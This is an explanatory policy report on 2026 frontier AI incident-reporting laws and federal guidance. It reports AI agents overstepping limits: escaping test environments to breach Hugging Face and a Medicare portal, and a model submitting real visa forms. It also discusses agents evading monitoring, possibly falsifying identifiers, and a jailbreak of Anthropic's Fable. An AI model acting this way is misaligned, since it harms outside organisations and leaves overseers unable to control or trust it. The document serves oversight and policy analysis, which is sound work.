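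The portal is behind a login, and the state's announcement did not name any registered companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The Act exempts incident reports, but not disclosure statements, from the state's public records law, so a journalist could probably request the ownership information in the statements.

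### What the register leaves out

A developer must publish a transparency report on its own website whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, but the register has no entries for individual models. The report covers the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

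Much of the information for a list of models will therefore exist, but on several companies' websites and in formats the companies choose. Models that a company uses only internally will have no such reports. DIGIT might be able to compile a list without a new law, because it can prescribe the contents of the disclosure statement and adopt rules to implement the Act.

The state also receives no live data. Large developers send DIGIT a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries can reveal risks that the developer has recognised, but the Act does not require developers to keep logs of what their models do or to send any to the state. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years, but this duty does not cover operational records.

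Section 1428 also gives DIGIT no power to remove a developer from the register for unsafe conduct, and neither do the other sections of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The attorney general can sue for financial penalties and DIGIT can write rules, but the Act does not authorise either to suspend a developer or restrict a model. A developer that keeps its statement current and pays its fines can therefore continue to operate under the Act, although the Act preserves remedies under other laws.

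Removing a developer from the register would be a blunt measure, because it would ban all of the company's frontier models in New York, including those without the fault. A power to restrict a single model would be more useful. To use it, the state would need to know which models exist.

At the end of October 2026, two New York legislators introduced a bill that would add some of these powers. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that state-licensed examiners would assess companies' safety practices, DIGIT could limit developers' computing power, and the attorney general could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York. Companies would also have to report quarterly how much of their AI research they had automated.

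The bill would also change who is covered, applying to companies that had spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, whatever their revenue. Under the present Act, a well-funded company with no product on sale may have too little revenue to count as a large developer, even if it is training one of the most capable models.

### How the three laws compare

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compared the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026). The paper describes all three as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Each company writes its own safety framework, but New York can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its framework. Illinois' law, SB 315, has similar requirements and adds independent audits of compliance.

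| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | From 2028 |

In New York, the 24-hour report goes to whichever authority is best placed to respond, such as the police, while the 72-hour report goes to DIGIT. If an AI agent disrupted a hospital's equipment, the developer would have to warn someone who could protect the patients before it had worked out what went wrong.

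The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs California's portal and also receives the summaries of risk from internal use. These summaries are normally due every three months in both California and New York. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a developer in California can set another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing, whereas in New York, DIGIT has to agree to the change.

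California's maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to the legislative tracking site BillTrack50. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.03 percent of revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent for most breaches. Unless a New York court counts many separate violations, damage to a company's reputation is likely to deter it more than the fine.

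New York requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, including developers whose revenue is below the threshold for registration. But the section on the attorney general's penalties covers only large developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law without facing a fine under that section.

The audits in Illinois may become the most important difference among the three laws, because they would give someone outside the company a reason to check whether it follows its own framework. The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors can examine. An auditor who reads only a developer's policies could miss an agent that evades its monitoring every week, just as PIP's certifier missed the fraud because it never examined the breast implants.

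### Which events developers must report

New York's Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and California lists the same four:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
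- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

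These definitions exclude many serious events. If a thief copied a model's weights but nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft in New York, even though the thief could use the weights for years. A developer that signed the EU's code of practice would have to report the theft within five days. If an unsupervised agent stole $20 million from a bank, the developer would probably not have to report that either, because the threshold is $1 billion. OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, but the breach fell below California's threshold because it caused no death, injury or loss on the required scale.

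Only the fourth category covers near misses. It requires a judgement about how far the model's behaviour increased catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first. In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe it has. The rules on consumer products presume that a company knows what a diligent investigation would have revealed. The Act has no such presumption, so a developer with weak monitoring may learn less and report less.

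The required contents of a report are also brief: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The model's name isn't required. DIGIT can ask for more on its form and should ask for the name, because otherwise neither the register nor the minimum report would show whether two incidents involved the same model. A developer that later discovers more "may" amend its report but doesn't have to. The federal rules on crashes of automated cars, by contrast, require companies to report important new information.

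### Who can read the reports

Incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use are exempt from disclosure under New York's public records law. From 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report for the governor and legislative leaders with "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents. The public may learn very little from it, because so few US companies build frontier systems that DIGIT may have to keep its descriptions vague to stop readers from guessing which company was involved.

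There are good reasons to keep some details secret. A report on how an agent escaped its controls could help others bypass the same controls, and a developer may write more candidly if its competitors can't read the result. But secrecy prevents customers and independent researchers from noticing that one company reports the same failure repeatedly. Surgeons had the same problem with the FDA's unpublished reports on medical devices. DIGIT could reduce this problem by promptly publishing the number and type of incidents, without technical details, rather than waiting for an annual summary.

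Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, although DIGIT must review only developers' reports and may choose whether to review the others. In September 2026, the attorney general's office also publicised a portal for tech workers who know of dangerous or potentially illegal AI development. California's law protects whistleblowers. An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company decided not to report an event, so these channels matter more for AI than for treadmills, whose owners can see that something has gone wrong.

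### The case for a light register

A register of companies takes little work to run or join. With perhaps ten developers to track, DIGIT's staff can know each one personally and reach someone responsible on the day of an incident. The developer has to gather some ownership records and keep its contacts up to date, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue.

A light regime is also easier to revise than a licensing system with fixed safety tests. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules by making companies disclose how they manage risks and letting public bodies check those disclosures. New York's Act similarly provides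 for revision by requiring DIGIT to recommend changes in its annual reports.

The weakness of this argument is that checks on developers are still underdeveloped. The Act gives DIGIT no power to inspect a developer or demand access to a model, and neither California nor New York requires an audit. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that much of what regulators know comes from voluntary disclosures or from employees who may risk their careers by speaking out. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

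A light register can therefore be a sensible first stage, but only if the state learns enough from it to know when to go further. Under the present definition of an incident, if DIGIT receives no reports in 2027, it will have no way to tell whether the models behaved safely or dozens of serious events fell below the threshold.

### Sharing reports between states

A developer's models are usually available in all 50 states, but most states have no comparable law and receive no reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulation as a secure channel for sharing reports with other states. New York's register is well placed for this because it belongs to the state's financial regulator.

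The RAISE Act already lets DIGIT pass incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments to other government bodies. Suppose a developer reports an incident to New York on the third day and to California on the fifteenth. If New York shared the report at once, California would learn of it 12 days earlier. Officials could also compare the accounts a company gave to different states. A similar comparison between agencies might have exposed Cruise's omissions sooner.

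Sharing remains optional, however, and DIGIT can weigh risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before it sends anything. New York's exemption keeps a shared report out of requests under New York law, but a court in another state could still order officials there to release their copy under that state's own records law. States would need to agree on confidentiality before exchanging the most sensitive reports. They would also have to secure the platform, since a collection of reports on how AI systems escape control would be valuable to an attacker.

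### The risk of federal preemption

Federal law could preempt, or override, these state regimes before they produce much evidence. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and created a task force to challenge conflicting state laws in court. A White House official told Newsday in September 2026 that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. Hochul called the president's approach an "abdication of responsibility".

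An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The task force would have to persuade a court to strike the law down, or Congress would have to override it with a federal law. Levy (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that in late October 2026 Congress was still doing little to regulate AI. If a court struck down one part of the RAISE Act, such as the register, the Act provides that the rest would remain in force.

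The patchwork objection is weaker for these three laws than for state AI laws in general. California and New York share their main definitions and thresholds, and a developer that reports within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three states. The audits in Illinois add a real cost, but other states could agree to accept the same audit.

New York's law also allows DIGIT to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. Developers would have to send New York a copy of each report at the same time. If a federal law overrode the state laws without creating a reporting duty, developers could again decide which incidents to disclose.

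## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and who was told

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. An agent is a model with software tools that let it carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged such escapes, and that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands might have occurred. Three incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show how much the existing reporting rules left to the developer.

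### Three incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the EU, published a technical report and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, says that such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

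A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its own investigation.

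In the third incident, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form as a test. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, along with several other unintended actions by its models.

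In the timeline below, "by" marks the latest possible date.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July | June | One in May, 19 in August |
| Discovery by the developer | By the end of July | About August | By 8 October |
| Notice to the organisation affected | By the end of July | September | 8 October |
| Notice to a government | EU, by 18 September | Australia, September | United States, 8 October |
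| Publication | July | By 23 September | 9 October, without naming the systems affected |

### Late discovery and late notice

The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach at least nine weeks after it happened. OpenAI spent the last month or so of that time investigating, and hadn't noticed the breach before then. Under a 72-hour deadline like New York's, Australia would have heard nearly four weeks sooner, but a deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice the breach. The State Department heard about the first visa application more than four months after the model submitted it.

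Reporting rules therefore depend on how well developers monitor their agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. An AI law could give developers a reason to monitor well by presuming, as the rules on consumer products do, that a company knows what a diligent investigation would have found.

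The email to a public inbox points to a simpler problem. New York's register will give state officials three contacts at each large developer, but developers also need a contact in every country where their agents might cause trouble. A government can provide one cheaply by publishing a single address that somebody monitors day and night.

In other cases, outsiders knew about the incident before the developer disclosed it. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that AI companies disclosed some escapes only after independent researchers found them.

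### Why the existing duties caught so little

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), lists the narrower duties that could apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people after a breach that exposes certain personal data. Both duties depend on a particular kind of harm, and 20 incomplete visa forms would not cause a loss to investors or a leak of personal data.

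Criminal law is also hard to apply to these events. The main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors could still argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct.

The state laws on frontier AI come closer, but California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Fischer and Presta judge that no agent breakout so far has clearly met the three states' definition of a critical safety incident, so New York's shorter deadline would probably have made no difference.

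It is unclear whether EU rules required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The breach killed and injured nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, so it arguably fell outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI reported the breach anyway. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which it could hardly have done as quickly without a notification. The EU rules don't require an independent external inquiry, and as GovAI points out, they don't require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry.

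Another gap is that many duties for AI models begin when a developer releases a product, but the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications both came from tests. Waiting until release makes little sense once an agent can reach the internet, because a test can then harm outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had to repair its systems.

### The White House moves from a demand to an offer

On 9 October 2026, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, Axios published a statement by the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the Force described disclosing and fixing such incidents as a national security obligation for all AI companies, not a voluntary step. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

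The Force warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But the task force couldn't create a legal duty by issuing a statement, and no general federal law supported the demand. A company that ignored it would have faced no fixed fine, but would have risked the administration's anger, which may matter a great deal to a company that wants government contracts.

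Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter in mid-October. The Force also asked Emil Michael, a senior Defence Department official, to design a process for AI developers to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials. By 12 November Michael could describe progress on national reporting standards.

At the November meeting, the Force also discussed how banks, energy companies and other operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software vendor's news page, instead described a 12-month limit on liability for AI companies. Constantin is the better source for what officials discussed because he relied on Reuters and an administration spokesperson.

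A formal offer followed in a memo dated 7 December, which gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage companies to report cyber threats voluntarily, including incidents they have no legal duty to disclose. The agencies are to examine their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that a report can bring. Companies remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. It is unclear whether the offer would help a developer whose own agent was the attacker, since the memo concerns threats that companies face.

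The Justice Department had already moved in a similar direction. In its guidance of 3 December, it told prosecutors that early detection and self-reporting can strongly support a finding that a company's compliance programme worked. Smalley (2026) adds in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that unplanned behaviour by an AI system doesn't by itself create criminal liability and that the guidance imposes no new legal duties.

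### Ten voluntary practices

On 16 October, three federal bodies published technical guidance for companies that train or test powerful agents: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) arranges ten voluntary practices in five stages:

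| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build readiness among the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Reduce and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming |
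| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. It can occur during development, evaluation or use, and need not affect an outside party. A near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

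These definitions cover far more than the state laws do. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies, even without deaths or billion-dollar losses. The visa applications probably qualify too, since the guidance lists unauthorised communication with outside parties as an example. An agent that makes unauthorised payments can also cause a control incident, even if it never breaks into a computer.

The guidance's definition of a control incident excludes cases where a criminal hides instructions on a web page and an agent follows them, because the agent's actions count as instructed. The victim might suffer the same damage as if the agent had acted without instructions. A reporting law that copied this definition would need a separate category for attacks that take over an agent.

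The agencies also describe the concept inconsistently. The NSA's announcement (2026) refers to actions "with real-world impacts", whereas the guidance includes incidents confined to the developer's own systems. The guidance's broader description is more useful to an authority, because an incident in which an agent disables a company's internal monitoring may be an early sign of a later attack on somebody else.

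Under the second practice, a company should score incidents and near misses by severity, rehearse its response, work with independent auditors, and set up a channel for outsiders to report what its agents have done to them. Such a channel could have led to earlier discovery, since an organisation's own security staff may notice an intruder before the developer does. Johnson reports that, under the guidance, companies should also avoid relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

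### What evidence to keep

An investigator who wants to apply the definition of a control incident has to establish what the operator asked for, what the agent did and which controls it compromised. That requires the developer to preserve at least:

- the exact version of the model and of the software that connected it to its tools
- the operator's instructions, and any outside text that could have redirected the agent
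- the agent's permissions and the limits in force at the time
- a complete record of its actions with times, including messages to other agents
- alerts from monitors, and what staff did about them
- network records that show which outside systems the agent reached

The record of outside text matters because it can show whether someone hijacked the agent to carry out an attack, which the definition excludes. Developers update their models often, so an investigator who doesn't know the exact version may test a later one and fail to reproduce the behaviour.

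One recommended security measure is for companies to run agents, where possible, on single-use infrastructure, which they discard after a test. This limits what an agent can leave behind, but it also makes evidence easier to lose, because traces of what the agent did may be discarded with the machine. To keep them, the developer needs to arrange before the test for the logs to be copied somewhere the agent can't alter them.

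A rule for agents should also require developers to keep logs for longer than six months, the minimum in China's Cybersecurity Law and the EU's AI Act, or to stop deleting them as soon as anyone suspects an incident. Anthropic's model filed its first visa application in May, and Anthropic notified the State Department in October. Under a six-month rule, Anthropic could have deleted the May logs in November, weeks after the notice and perhaps before an outside investigator had asked for them.

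NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing incident information among the areas for further work.

### What to tell the government

In the visa case, Anthropic's disclosure let the State Department establish which form the model had used, how many applications it had sent and in which months, so staff could look for the records and check their systems. The company also told the Super Intelligence Force that the activity had stopped. A first notice should therefore give the affected systems, the dates, the agent's actions, the model involved, whether the agent is still running and whom to call.

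A developer can supply most of this within a day or two of discovery. The cause takes longer to find and can follow in a second report. OpenAI in effect accepted this sequence in its apology to Australia, and the EU already allows an incomplete first report on high-risk systems.

A public report can give less detail than the notice to officials. Anthropic's public report of 9 October confirmed several incidents without naming the systems affected. Withholding the names gives an affected organisation time to fix a weakness before others learn where it is, but if the names were never published, outsiders could not check the company's account.

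### GovAI's seven recommendations

The federal guidance advises companies, while GovAI addresses lawmakers who could turn such advice into duties. Its brief came out on 18 September 2026, four weeks before the ten practices, and the two overlap considerably:

| GovAI's recommendation | Closest federal measure by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make reporting of near misses mandatory | Voluntary guidance that defines and scores near misses |
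| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Voluntary guidance for all three |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Advice to work with outside auditors and evaluators |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | No separate practice |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Practice 5, on evidence |
| Try out safe harbours for early and candid reports | The memo of 7 December |
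| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Practices 7 and 10, without a duty |

Attribution means tracing an action to the agent and developer responsible for it. A company that finds an intruder on its network sees traffic from an unfamiliar computer, which could belong to a criminal, a rival state or an AI developer running a test. Outside researchers found further incidents in 2026 that they linked to OpenAI's agents, but Merken and Scarcella describe the connection as alleged. If agents carried an identifier that matched a registry entry, the victim could contact the right developer within hours. But an agent that has escaped its controls might hide or falsify its identifier, so developers would also need to keep their own network records.

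Independent investigation would most affect what an authority learns. OpenAI chose to let METR investigate after the Hugging Face breach, but another company could refuse. Critics cited by Johnson also question why AI companies rely on a small group of little-known nonprofits instead of established firms that specialise in cyberattacks. A law could let the authority choose the investigator, as the AI Office can when it evaluates a model.

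### Should developers have to report near misses?

Serious accidents are rare, so an authority that hears only about those has little to learn from. Near misses are more common and often have the same causes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents. The uses it mentions for the reports include finding new risks and judging whether safety measures work.

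In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. AI developers are in a similar position if one of them discovers that its agents can defeat a kind of monitoring that the others also use.

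An authority with enough staff could handle a report on every escape, though the volume of reports is a common objection. If a thousand escapes had occurred over the three summer months, the annual rate would be about 4,000, fewer than half of the 9,574 reports that the US car safety agency expects each year about automated driving. The authority could not handle a separate report on every blocked attempt to reach a forbidden website, since a busy developer's agents might make thousands of those in a day, but counts by type would be enough for them.

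A harder problem is that deciding what "could have caused harm" requires judgement. Two honest companies may classify the same event differently, and a dishonest one can call almost anything harmless. Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour also produce near misses, so a company that tests thoroughly may appear more dangerous than one that hardly tests. If officials or journalists compare companies' near-miss totals, they will discourage the testing they want companies to do.

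Lawmakers can reduce this problem by defining near misses through observable facts. For example, the law could require a report whenever an agent reaches a computer outside its permitted area, switches off its monitoring, or is stopped by a human before it completes a forbidden action. The company would report these events whether or not it thought harm was likely, and the authority would judge their importance.

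### Aviation's confidential reports

After the crash near Dulles, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting near misses, but many pilots didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of what went wrong. Analysts may call the sender for more details, then remove names and other identifying facts before adding the account to a public database. If a report describes an immediate hazard, NASA alerts the people who can fix it. The FAA cannot use a report to punish the sender unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

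The sender also gets some protection if the FAA learns of a violation from another source. The agency waives the fine or licence suspension if the sender reported within ten days, didn't break the rule deliberately, and hasn't had a violation in the previous five years, though it can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents, which airlines and pilots must report through separate mandatory channels.

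Only part of this arrangement would transfer to AI. Aviation has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name usually conceals who sent a report. But few companies build frontier models, so a description of an unusual agent could be enough to identify the company. NASA also receives reports mainly from individuals, whereas most AI proposals concern reports by companies. An engineer who saw a manager ignore an incident would need more protection from the employer than from the regulator.

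It would be easier to copy the practice of keeping the collection of reports separate from punishment. A technical body such as NIST could collect reports of near misses and publish the lessons, and another authority could receive the mandatory reports of serious incidents. The Super Intelligence Force instead put a Defence Department official in charge of designing the reporting process. Developers may hesitate to be candid about their failures with a department that could also be their customer.

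### How far a safe harbour should go

A safe harbour is a promise of reduced penalties or liability for those who report early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends one because developers are reluctant to disclose information that could increase their legal exposure. The visa case shows why they might be reluctant, since Anthropic reported conduct to the government that officials might otherwise never have connected with the company.

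A safe harbour encourages reporting only if there is a penalty to avoid. Pilots file reports with NASA partly because doing so can spare them an FAA licence suspension for the same mistake. An AI developer faces no federal fine for failing to report an escaped agent, so an offer to reduce federal penalties gives it little reason to come forward unless it fears prosecution or action by a consumer protection agency. A safe harbour would be worth more to developers if they also had a duty to report, with substantial fines for failing to do so.

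Federal agencies also control only their own penalties. Without an act of Congress, they can't stop a state from enforcing its laws or a victim from suing, and they have no say over what Australia does about its Medicare portal. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that shared threat data with the government, but that protection was unreliable by late 2026. Constantin wrote in November that the Act would expire the next month, while Stan wrote in December that Congress had let its protections lapse in January.

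If the safe harbour were too generous, a company could neglect its security and then escape the consequences by filing a report the day before a newspaper exposed the breach. If it also covered private claims, victims would have to bear their own losses. The aviation rule handles the first problem by excluding deliberate violations and repeat offenders, and the second by still allowing lawsuits.

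A reasonable version for AI would reduce regulatory fines for a developer that reported within a few days of discovery, preserved the evidence and corrected the fault. A developer that gave a false or incomplete account would not qualify, since otherwise a prompt but misleading report like Cruise's could earn the reduction.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests a financial incentive for voluntary schemes. Developers would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Suppose a developer deposited $50 million and recovered $10 million a year. If it hid an incident in the third year, after two repayments, it could lose the remaining $30 million, ten times New York's maximum fine for a repeated violation.

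## The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced two of the most capable AI models off the market, although no federal law required developers to register a model or obtain a licence for it. The Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on 12 June and began restoring general access on 1 July.

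### Mythos and the executive order of 2 June

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company considered it too dangerous to release to the public. It first gave access to 12 US technology and financial firms so they could fix their software before criminals found the same flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more US companies then got access, and that the administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

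The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

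The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another section preserves agencies' powers under existing laws, so the order does not rule out restrictions on those models. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law ten days later without breaching the order, though a developer could reasonably have expected otherwise.

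### The shutdown on 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

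The next day senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). They had consulted the NSA and wanted Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amodei argued that the jailbreak worked only in a specific case. Herrera and Nolan report that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to fix the fault or remove the models.

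At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The requirement applied "until further notice" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026), with civil and criminal penalties for violations. The letter let Americans keep using the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

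Fable had hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic. One customer, Legion LegalTech, is a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models for dangers.

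### Is using a model an export?

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. This one cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

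The second power fits the order badly, since the restriction also covered Britons and Canadians. A larger problem is that Fable's users receive only its answers, while the model's weights stay on computers that Anthropic or its cloud providers control. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote access to software was not in itself an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

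The government could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument but doubts that the possibility of copying makes access an export. The government could also reply that instructions for a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology, an argument Rozenshtein (2026) raises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.

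### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees, but Fable remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands.

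The government did not publish the conditions for lifting the controls. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests, which go to the older model Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also made four commitments:

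- to give the government earlier access to models and safeguards for testing
- to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work with other developers on a common voluntary standard

Anthropic's tests cast doubt on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had used it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one of them. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company stood to benefit from that result, but other researchers could check it by giving the same task to the same models.

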